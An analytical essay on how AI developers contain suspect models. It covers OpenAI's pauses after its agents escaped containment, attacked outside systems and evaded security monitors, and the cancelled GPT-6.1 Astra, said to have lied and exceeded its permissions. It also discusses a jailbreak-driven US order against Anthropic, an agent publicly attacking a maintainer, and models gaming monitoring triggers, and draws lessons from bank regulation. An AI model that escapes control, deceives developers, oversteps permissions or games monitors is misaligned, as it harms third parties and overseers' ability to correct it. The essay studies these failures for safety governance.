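OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September and said it had paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. It said it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and making more attempts to break its own system. It also said it would not resume training the model involved. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company planned a new training run with better alignment training instead.

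The pause was short. On 23 October, OpenAI disclosed that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, with extra safeguards and no internet access during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

The table sets out each pause beside the work that continued:

| Start | What OpenAI paused | What continued | How the pause ended |
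|---|---|---|---|
| July, after the breach | Advanced research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Customer products and other research | OpenAI restored workloads one at a time |
| Late July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models planned for release | Customer products and other research | After two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| 7 August | Work on Astra below the new security standard | Work on Astra that met the standard | Workloads resumed as they met the standard |
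| By 25 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Customer products, including GPT-6 Astra | Work resumed on 1 October |

Customers apparently kept everything they had and gained two new models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days after the second incident and three days before disclosing it. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs 50%*, reported that GPT-6 Astra remained on sale as the strongest of the three. OpenAI had trained the two new models with methods similar to Astra's, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026).

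On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. But according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether a model stays within its permissions and reports its actions truthfully.

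Unlike most of the measures in O'Brien and colleagues' catalogue, OpenAI's pauses restricted its own research and didn't affect customers. That was a sensible place to start, because both incidents happened during training or testing, and the released models had safeguards that the research runs lacked. It also protected OpenAI's revenue, so an outsider can't tell from the pauses alone which reason mattered more.

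### Did OpenAI act on weaker evidence?

In July, OpenAI paused its research only after its agents had attacked another company, although there had been earlier signs of trouble. In June an agent had got past restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics, and the authorities heard about it only in September, as TechSpot reports. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical LessWrong post about the company's technical report on the breach, objects that nobody halted the work or told senior people in response to early warning signs. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents.

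Less disruptive responses can't lead an organization to act on weaker evidence if nobody looks for that evidence or passes it on. Before the breach, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model used tools, because it concentrated on the runs it thought most dangerous. It therefore had little evidence for deciding whether to act on the others.

The August restriction is better evidence that partial steps bring action forward. OpenAI restricted work on Astra within a day of deciding that it could not rule out critical hacking ability, and 25 days before it announced that the model had that ability. A company whose only option was to stop all work on its next flagship would probably have waited for firmer results. By pausing only the work that fell short of the new standard, OpenAI could act at once and keep developing the model.

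Other factors may explain its speed. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required stronger safeguards for a model at that level. The Hugging Face breach, less than three weeks earlier, would also have made any company nervous. And developers can test hacking ability fairly directly, by giving a model a protected system and seeing whether it gets in. They have no equally good test for whether a model will choose to attack something, so the same company might be slower to act on suspicions of misalignment.

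The August pause may also have been related to misalignment. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* says that at least one model that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July belonged to the Astra class, although it was not the version intended for release. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. Both statements could be true, since they may refer to different versions and different targets. But a restriction on "Astra" protects people only if it also covers closely related models that might behave the same way.

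OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results, before the model reached any customers. This is the clearest case in the sequence of a developer taking severe action without waiting for public harm. As with troglitazone, having a replacement made the decision easier. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and had done better in the same two evaluations.

### Did the second incident bring a stronger step?

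September's incident was much smaller than July's, but OpenAI's response was broader. In July the company stopped runs with particular abilities and reviewed them one by one. In September it stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models all at once, and abandoned the model involved.

The second pause was clearly broader but probably shorter. It lasted at most 11 days, counting from the day of the incident, whereas the summer's pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, and longer for the largest run. People outside the company can't easily tell whether a complete stop of 11 days is a greater burden than a partial one of several weeks.

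A stronger response made sense even if OpenAI thought its models were no more dangerous than before. Kahn argues that the second incident suggests the August improvements were insufficient. After September, OpenAI had good reason to think its controls were less effective than it had believed, which also lowers the threshold for shutdown.

Public pressure could also explain the wider pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently backed a call for developers to slow down while safeguards caught up, and he spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September, two days before the company disclosed the incident. The incident came while OpenAI was disclosing a series of older ones, including the Australian case. A company in that position might have paused its research after almost any new incident.

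When OpenAI restarted, it barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models. A complete ban is a clear line of the kind Schelling described. But the model in the September incident wasn't supposed to have internet access either. The ban works only if the barrier that enforces it holds, and that barrier had already failed twice.

On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed work, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI's published conditions for resuming had required it to close one gap and search for others, but allowed it to restart even if the search found more. Under a stricter condition, a company might never be able to restart, because large computer systems always have some weaknesses, but a looser one lets the company decide for itself when it has searched enough.

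OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause after it had ended, and the October restart 22 days after it happened. During those 22 days, people outside the company could not object to the restart, and those who thought its most advanced research was still on hold were wrong.

*OpenAI Pauses Advanced AI Model After Repeated Security Evasions* reports that OpenAI took a different approach to another internal model, pausing all access after it repeatedly evaded security controls. The company then built monitoring that examines an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately, and brought the model back for limited internal use. When OpenAI repeated the scenarios in which the old safeguards had failed, the new ones caught significantly more. Stopping first and restoring access in stages suits a model like this. But repeating old failures only tests whether a developer has dealt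 with known problems, and September's incident came from a gap OpenAI had missed.

### Did the pauses replace a fuller one?

At Davis-Besse, investigators could compare the compromise with the draft shutdown order it replaced. The public has no equivalent document for OpenAI, so the pauses are consistent with at least two very different accounts of what the company would have done if it had been unable to partly restrict its models.

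The effect of the partial pauses depends on what OpenAI would otherwise have done after the July breach. If it would have kept training and fixed its security as it went, the pauses made everyone safer. If it would have stopped all advanced training until outside experts had searched its systems, the pauses replaced a better response, and without them the September incident would not have happened when it did. Minutes of the July and August meetings might show which it would have done, and some may eventually become public because the Senate is investigating the breach.

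Until then, past behaviour is the best guide, and it supports the first account. If Axios was right that no leading developer had publicly slowed a model over its hacking abilities before, the industry did not normally respond with a complete stop. With the invented figures used for the mock jurors, partial steps are better on average if there was more than a 15% chance that the company would otherwise have carried on, a threshold that seems easy to meet. However, the company might have behaved differently after such a public attack.

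Critics can point out that the largest run restarted on 28 August, 23 days before the second incident. OpenAI had said within days of restricting Astra that it still intended to release it, and work resumed after each pause. A longer halt might have given the company time to find the remaining gap, or it might have achieved nothing, because the gap would have stayed open until somebody looked in the right place. The model that got out was an internal research model and may have been unrelated to the run that restarted in August.

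According to TechSpot, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wanted far more than a longer halt and thinks companies that can't control their AI systems should shut down. That would close down all of a company's models, including any safe ones. With a suspect AI, the narrower choice is whether to give up that particular model. OpenAI did so twice, when it permanently stopped training the model involved in September and when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its earlier partial steps had not prevented it from going further.

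OpenAI could still have used both models internally, so neither decision was necessarily a full shutdown. Both models were also much cheaper to drop because they had no customers. Suppose a full shutdown in the one-shot example costs 20 instead of 100 because nobody depends on the model yet. The threshold for shutdown then falls from 22.5% to 2.5%, while the threshold for the partial step stays at 1.7%, so a developer should hardly ever stop at a partial step with such a model. OpenAI's willingness to abandon unreleased models is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with GPT-6 Astra.

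It is most plausible that partial steps, such as safeguards, replaced full shutdown for the models already on sale. OpenAI knew by 1 September that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, would go for decoy targets in more than half of the tests. It relied on the safeguards rather than withdrawing the model, and said that those in use at the time of the July breach would have prevented it. If this is right, customers lost nothing and the risk was small. But the estimate comes from OpenAI's own retrospective tests, and outsiders can't measure how well the safeguards work.

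The failed stop in September makes that estimate somewhat less reassuring. OpenAI had said that the monitoring on the public version of Astra would resemble what it used internally, and would automatically stop activity that might be unauthorized. Three weeks later, an automatic stop failed inside the company. The two systems may differ in the part that broke, and interrupting one customer's task is easier than halting a training run. Still, the failure was a reason to test the public system again before relying on it, and weeks without an incident while the safeguards were on would not replace that test.

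### A narrow order that became a wide one

Almost the reverse of OpenAI's experience happened at Anthropic in June, when customers lost all access to two models because the company could not carry out a milder restriction in time.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, and calls the order unprecedented. The order would have let Americans keep using both models. But Anthropic could not reliably tell customers' nationalities in real time, as VPNCentral's *Anthropic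 Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* explains, so it disabled the models for everyone.

The government feared misuse because of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, according to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Anthropic disagreed with the order. It said that the jailbreak worked only in narrow circumstances and had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could do the same. *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access* (Padmanabhan, 2026) describes the company's approach as several layers of protection meant to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive rather than impossible, with monitoring to detect and shut down attacks.

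A ban on particular users would have done little if the government had suspected the models themselves. American employees could presumably still run both models inside Anthropic, so even the wider suspension was not a full shutdown.

The case is still useful because a developer with a suspect AI could run into the same problem. It may want to remove web access from agents but not from ordinary chats, or keep the model running only for hospitals. If its software can't make these distinctions, the developer can't take the milder step and has to either leave the model alone or restrict far more than it meant to.

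An authority that orders a narrow restriction without checking whether the developer can apply it may cause much more disruption than it expects. In the one-shot example, the partial step is the right choice when the probability of danger is 5%. But if the developer can comply only by shutting the model down, the loss is 100, twice the loss from doing nothing.

Nobody can say whether the US government would have directly ordered a suspension for all customers. It may have known that a nationality ban would have this effect, or it may have considered the loss to American customers acceptable. If it neither expected nor wanted a wider suspension, then a step that seemed likely to cause little disruption led to a severe one that the evidence alone would not have produced. The argument that partial steps make organizations too timid does not cover this case, where a partial step led to stronger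 action instead of delaying it.

Schenck reported the models' return on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By 22 September, OpenAI was comparing its new models with a successor, Fable 5.1, so the interruption had not ended the product line. A developer is no better prepared for the next order if the government just drops the first, but one that learns to check who its users are could comply with a similar order later without disconnecting everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note on the order, advises companies to consider whether they need controls that take account of users' nationality.

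Building such controls in advance costs money and may intrude on customers' privacy. To prepare for misalignment, it is more useful to give the model's abilities separate switches, so that staff can turn off web access, code execution or long-running tasks and leave the rest running. Those switches would have done little for Anthropic in June, because the order concerned who was using the models, not what the models could do.

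## Can rules written in advance stop a response from stalling?

A company may have all the controls it needs over a suspect AI and still put off shutting it down fully. It could guard against this by deciding in advance what evidence will require it to act. The United States has tried such rules on a large scale with failing banks, which regulators can restrict in several ways before closing them.

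### How waiting went wrong in the 1980s

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money for decades at fixed rates, mostly to people buying homes. The rate on three-month government debt rose from 6.49% in January 1980 to 16.30% in May 1981, according to *The Cost of Buying Time* (Thomson, 1993). As interest rates rose, thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages, and many soon owed more than their assets were worth.

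At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts were insolvent, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, which insures bank deposits. Closing them would have cost the thrifts' own insurance fund about $25 billion, but the fund had only $6.3 billion. The regulator let most of them stay open, a policy known as forbearance. A thrift's capital is what its owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts. The regulator made thrifts look healthier by cutting the capital they needed from 5% of insured deposits to 3%, and by letting them spread some losses over ten years and count the part not yet recorded as an asset.

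Interest rates fell after 1982 and some thrifts recovered, but Thomson reports that most of the troubled ones did not. Officials had a reasonable argument for waiting, which was that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when rates fell. But the owners of troubled thrifts had little of their own money left to lose, and they kept the profit from risky loans that paid off while the insurance fund bore the losses on the rest. The thrifts that failed later in the decade more than doubled their assets between 1982 and 1985. By 1987, bad loans accounted for almost all of the industry's remaining problems.

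The crisis eventually cost about $160 billion. Comparing this with $25 billion exaggerates the cost of waiting, because the larger figure includes thrifts that were still solvent in 1982. Thomson cites a study of 1,130 thrifts that estimated the cost of delay at $66 billion in 1990 dollars. Another study found that forbearance was not particularly costly, but most of the research contradicts this finding.

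Regulators of ordinary banks also preferred gentle methods. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases of banks that had trouble meeting capital standards. The regulators had wide discretion over what to do and usually chose to work informally with the bank. In about half of the 72 cases, the regulators' efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the cause of the problem.

### A ladder that regulators have to climb

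Later that year Congress took away some of that discretion. Under the law, which appears in FDIC's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act*, regulators "shall" take prompt corrective action to resolve a bank's problems at the least possible long-term loss to the insurance fund. The law sorts banks into five categories by their capital. These were the main limits at the time of the 2008 financial crisis:

| Category | Capital as a share of assets, weighted by risk | Capital as a share of all assets | Main consequence |
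|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Stronger measures, such as selling new shares or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Not used | 2% or less | Closure, generally within 90 days |

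A bank that misses either limit falls into one of the middle categories. Regulators close a bank while it still has a little capital, so that in theory its assets cover its deposits and the insurance fund loses nothing.

The regulator can choose something other than closure at the 90-day limit if the FDIC agrees and they put their reasons in writing. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless they make it again, so they have to keep justifying the delay. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized after about a year, they must close it unless it meets strict conditions.

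### Why the rules acted too late in 2008

Few banks failed in the years after the law passed, so its first serious test was the financial crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, and only 30 were still open and out of trouble. The other 46 had merged or dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund.

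All 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without ever entering the lower categories. After adjusting for differences in the banks' condition, GAO found that losses were one to three percentage points lower at banks that had gone through the process, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

If regulators close a bank when its capital falls to 2% of its assets, the deposit insurance fund should not lose more than a quarter of those assets. Some of the loss comes after closure, because a failed bank's loans sell cheaply. But losses this large also suggest that the banks reported far more capital than they had.

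Reported capital falls only when a bank recognizes a loss. For example, a bank might have assets of 100 and capital of 5 when borrowers stop repaying loans worth 12, of which it will eventually recover half. Until it writes off the other 6, it still reports capital of 5 and looks well capitalized. After the write-off, its capital is minus 1, and it has dropped past every category at once. Something like this happened often in the crisis. Of the 270 failed banks, 40% were already significantly or critically undercapitalized when they first entered the process, and nearly half failed within two quarters of becoming undercapitalized.

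Other measures gave earlier warning. At the end of 2007, loans in arrears and similar bad assets made up 3.2% of assets at banks that would later fail, mostly in 2009 and 2010, and 1% at healthy banks. GAO combined several such measures in a statistical model. In early 2008, the model put the chance of failing within a year at about 20% for the banks that later failed without triggering the process, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

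However, an early measure didn't guarantee early action. Regulators already had watch lists that used much of this information, and most of the failed banks had been on one, typically for 631 days before they failed. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, 28% had faced no enforcement action until their last 90 days, compared with 8% of banks that failed later. Regulators had to act when a bank's capital fell too low, which happened late, but nothing required them to act when a bank was put on a watch list.

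Congress had tried to combine the two. The 1991 law also called for numerical standards for a bank's asset quality and earnings, which would have required action before capital fell. In 1994 Congress made these standards flexible, and regulators rarely used them afterwards.

GAO's figures may understate the benefits of prompt corrective action. Banks often hold extra capital to avoid falling into the lower categories, and a bank that succeeded would not appear among the 569. Regulators, especially state officials who had rarely closed a bank and were under pressure to wait, also valued the law as a guide to closing banks.

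An AI developer could easily choose a measure that lags as much as capital does. Confirmed harm to customers is simple to count, but restricting the model may be pointless by the time enough harm has been confirmed. Attempts to get past a control, or unexplained gaps in a model's logs, would appear earlier but cause more false alarms.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after the Hugging Face breach. In its statement of 18 August 2026, OpenAI says it expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. The alerts come from automated monitoring. Detectors inside the model check every token (a word or part of a word) it generates and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its written reasoning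 and the whole sequence of events. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the teams.

The rule matters most when nobody knows what happened. Suppose that 10 of 100 top-priority alerts are genuine. Within half an hour, staff can prove that 60 of the false alerts are false and that 4 of the genuine ones are genuine, which leaves 36 unresolved. A company that paused only when it had proof of danger would pause 4 times. Under OpenAI's rule, it would also pause for the 36 unresolved alerts, stopping 6 more genuine incidents but making 30 unnecessary pauses. This is worthwhile if letting a genuine incident continue does more than five times as much harm as an unnecessary pause, which seems likely when the pause stops a single training run and the incident may be a cyberattack.

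OpenAI placed the burden of proof the same way when it restricted Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking ability, as Axios reported. OpenAI had time to weigh that decision. The 30-minute rule leaves staff little choice and makes it harder for them to keep asking for more evidence.

Even if everything works, the rule can take an hour to stop a model, because OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and then gives staff another 30. The failed automatic stop in September took much longer. The rule also applies only to the activity that set off the alert, so other copies of the model can keep running. OpenAI's statement sets no similar deadline for a full shutdown. A model that quietly gave bad research advice might never cross a security boundary, and so might never trigger an alert.

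The research team is one of the teams that can clear an alert. It may want its experiment to continue, so it could be tempted to accept an innocent explanation in the model's written reasoning. Fortune notes that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives, although OpenAI says it designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. Staff should therefore clear an alert only with evidence from outside the model, such as a log showing that someone had authorized the access.

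### When does an AI incident become an emergency?

Few rules written in advance cover any response more serious than pausing one activity. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI should trigger an emergency response. Companies' published safety frameworks also differed in how they escalated risks.

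Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and tried them on ten incidents. Five called for international coordination, two for an alert to other countries and three for neither. Coordination need not involve a shutdown, so these results don't show how often the criteria would lead to a model being taken out of use.

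In the incident closest to the case of a suspect model, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its work. The criteria classed this as an alert, which is reasonable for other governments, since one person suffered limited harm. For the agent's developer, it would be strong evidence about how the model behaves when someone gets in its way. A threshold based on harm done can therefore miss evidence about how the model behaves.

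Gomez and colleagues found this problem in existing laws. Under California's SB 53, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents, the escape or theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Yet a developer may know its weights got out but never learn what happened to them. The only trigger they found that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Under their own criteria, the response would escalate at once if weights escaped or the developer lost control, much as countries must report a single case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak.

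They also recommend counting related incidents together, as EU rules for financial companies already require. This would catch a model that causes many small problems and make it harder for staff to stay below a limit by treating each problem as separate. Ten incidents, which the researchers chose and judged themselves, are too few to show how often the criteria would fail, but enough to reveal gaps in the definitions.

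Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes different responses for accidents and for AIs that deliberately resist control. Accidents, such as several AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, would trigger automatic stops that act quickly and are easy to reset, like those that halt trading when share prices collapse. An AI that works against its operators would face increasingly severe measures, each of which would stay in place until people had verified that the threat was gone.

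A developer often won't know at first whether an incident is an accident or the work of a hostile model. In OpenAI's September incident, for example, the first alert could not have shown whether the model was looking for a way out or had stumbled on one. If staff mistake a hostile model's actions for an accident, they may reset it within minutes. It is safer to stop the model automatically and restart it as though it were hostile, although this makes every false alarm more disruptive.

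Gruetzemacher would also design the automatic stop to disconnect the AI if the stop itself fails. This would have helped in September. The design suits a training run better than hospital software, where an unexpected disconnection could cause harm. Gruetzemacher also advises against triggering the most drastic measures automatically in nearly all cases, because a false alarm that shut down a power grid, for example, would be a catastrophe.

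### What governments can order

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Under Article 93 it can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

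The Commission may use these powers but doesn't have to, however strong the evidence, as was the case for American bank regulators before 1991. Before it can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, it needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern", a higher standard than being unable to rule out a danger. It can also discuss the problem with the provider first, accept a promise to reduce the risk, make the promise binding and close the matter. A binding promise is better than the informal bargain at Davis-Besse, but the Commission could similarly stop there instead of taking stronger action.

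The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. So it could make a developer withdraw a model from customers but still let it run inside the company, where both of OpenAI's escapes began.

In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside AI companies, let the government block risky training, and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The power to block training would still depend on an official's willingness to use it. The waiting period would apply automatically, so nobody would have to argue for it when a new model looked promising, but it would also delay work on safe models.

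Some members of Congress want to go further and are stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A working switch would make shutdown possible, but someone would still have to decide when to use it.

### Choosing the triggers

A developer can set its own triggers for full shutdown without waiting for legislation, but it must decide how sensitive to make them. Suppose it has restricted 100 suspect models, of which 10 are dangerous. A strict trigger, such as a proven break-in, would shut down 3 of the dangerous models and 1 of the safe ones. A sensitive trigger, such as any attempt to get around a control, would shut down 8 dangerous models and 18 safe ones.

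With the costs from the one-shot example, shutting down a dangerous model instead of leaving it restricted saves 310, and shutting down a safe one wastes 90. The strict trigger saves 840 in total and the sensitive one 860, because the sensitive trigger's extra false alarms cancel nearly all the benefit of catching more dangerous models. If a replacement model reduces the cost of a shutdown from 100 to 40, the strict trigger saves 1,080 and the sensitive one 2,420. Sensitive triggers therefore make most sense for short stops and for models that are easy to replace. Permanently withdrawing a widely used model requires stronger evidence.

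Bank regulators face the same trade-off. If they had intervened at every bank that GAO's model gave a 20% chance of failing within the year, about four in five of those banks would not have failed in that time. That error rate would be acceptable for an extra inspection but not for closure. The FDIC agreed that the rules needed improvement but worried that triggers based on anything other than capital could have unintended consequences.

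People also find ways around a trigger. In the 1980s the thrifts' own regulator helped them avoid one by lowering the capital requirement and changing how they measured capital. A developer could do the same by redefining a "serious incident" after four had occurred. To prevent this, it could rule that no change to a trigger applies to a model already under suspicion. But it would then sometimes have to follow a rule it knew was badly written.

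The model might also game the trigger if it knows what the monitoring counts. Keeping the details secret would help, but then outsiders could not check whether the company had followed its rule. The company could give an outside evaluator the full list of what the monitoring counts and publish only a summary.

### A restriction that runs out

Fixed triggers don't help when the evidence stays inconclusive. To handle this, a developer could give each restriction an expiry date, after which the model goes offline unless someone renews the restriction. The burden of making a case would then shift, at each expiry date, from the people who want to stop the model to those who want to keep it running.

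The stronger the suspicion, the sooner a restriction should expire. In the earlier example of an inquiry that took several months, restriction was worth planning for about six months at most if the model had a 10% chance of being dangerous. At 30%, restriction was the wrong choice even for a three-month inquiry.

Renewal can become a formality. If a committee has a 90% chance of renewing a restriction each month, whatever the evidence, there is a 39% chance that the restriction will still be in force in the tenth month. The bank law deals with this by eventually imposing much stricter conditions for keeping a bank open. A developer could similarly allow two renewals, each with a written account of what the inquiry has learned since the previous decision, and require its board to approve any more.

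The main drawback of an expiry date is that a model may go offline shortly before an inquiry would have cleared it. A deadline also gives investigators a reason to rush, and anyone who wants the model taken offline a reason to delay the inquiry. Allowing extra time to finish a specific test would reduce these problems, as long as the test has its own end date.

### Who decides, and with how much freedom

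The team that built a model will find it hard to judge when to give up on it. Supervision of the thrifts had a similar problem. According to the FDIC, the thrifts owned the regional banks that supervised them, and the supervisors often did not act on examiners' recommendations. A safety committee whose budget or bonuses depend on the product would be in much the same position.

Moving the decision outside the product team also has drawbacks. Outsiders know less about the model and depend on the team for information, as California's regulators depended on Cruise. They may be too cautious, because people will blame them for a disaster but rarely thank them for keeping a safe model available. They may also be slow, which matters when a model is doing harm overnight. A developer can avoid the delay by letting any engineer on duty stop a model, while leaving the decision to restart it to people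 outside the team. This would lead to more unnecessary stops, but most should be short.

Independent people can still be too lenient, as bank regulators sometimes were in the 1980s, but there is also evidence that the regulators' discretion worked fairly well. According to the FDIC's *History of the Eighties*, 2,826 of the banks it supervised received one of the two worst safety ratings between 1980 and 1994, and 77% of them survived or found a buyer without the FDIC's money. A rule that closed every bank with a bad rating would have closed many that could recover.

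This argues more against closing banks at the first sign of trouble than against the 1991 law, which requires closure only when a bank has almost no capital left. The survival figure also somewhat overstates how well the banks recovered, because more than half of the survivors merged with another bank or became part of a larger group. The symposium volume of the FDIC's *History of the Eighties* offers a stronger objection to the law. It found that regulators in the 1980s usually restricted troubled banks before the 1991 law would have required them to, and that closing banks as early as the law demands would have saved little compared with the total cost of the failures.

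The thrifts' regulator lacked the money to close them and let many grow rapidly, while troubled banks usually shrank after regulators stepped in. Discretion did much less damage when regulators used it to contain the problem. A developer with a record of acting early needs strict rules less, but few developers have had enough suspect models to establish such a record.

The bank law leaves regulators some discretion, mainly to be stricter. They can treat a bank they find unsafe as though it were in a lower category than its capital suggests. A developer's rules could likewise set a minimum response and let staff go further. The rules would still need an exception for cases where a shutdown would endanger people, such as patients in a hospital that relies on the model. Otherwise staff would probably break the rules the first time following them would be indefensible, and take them less seriously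 afterwards.

### Lifting a restriction

The rules also need to cover how a model gets back to normal use. Without a stated test, the company may lift a restriction because customers complain, or keep it longer than necessary, as probably happened with clozapine.

Months without incident under restriction are weak evidence of safety, so a good test would require more. The developer could require an explanation of the original behaviour, a correction that works in situations the engineers didn't use when designing it, and agreement from someone outside the company that both are convincing. Gruetzemacher suggests bringing AI systems back in a "safe mode", with limited functions, until verification is complete.

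Some safe models may never pass a strict test. If nobody can explain why a model misbehaved, the restriction becomes permanent or, if it has an expiry date, leads to a shutdown. A looser test would let those safe models return, along with some dangerous ones. The developer should choose between these risks before it knows which model is involved, because afterwards it will be tempted to fit the test to the model. It also needs to keep some of the test's contents out of training, or a model could learn to pass without becoming any safer.

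### Practising a full shutdown

Somani and colleagues recommend that developers agree on escalation procedures and practise them regularly. A full rehearsal would test shutting down every copy of the model, internal and public, not just the automatic stop on a single training run. It would also show which services fail without the model, including any the company needs for the investigation.

Practice can reduce the loss a shutdown causes, which lowers the threshold for ordering one. In the one-shot example, reducing that loss from 100 to 80 lowers the threshold from 22.5% to 17.5%. Advance notice has helped in banking. FDIC officials told GAO that the 90 days before closure gave possible buyers time to study a failing bank, which led to higher bids. A developer could likewise tell customers the date on which a restricted model may go offline, so that they can arrange a replacement. Some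 customers would leave early, which is a loss if the model turns out to be safe.

Rehearsals interrupt work and may cause failures. A model that can read the plans or remember the exercise could also learn how its developer shuts it down. The developer should keep plans and records of rehearsals where its models can't reach them, and rehearse first on internal copies when few people are using them. But it should eventually include the public service, where a shutdown would be most disruptive and staff have the least experience with one.
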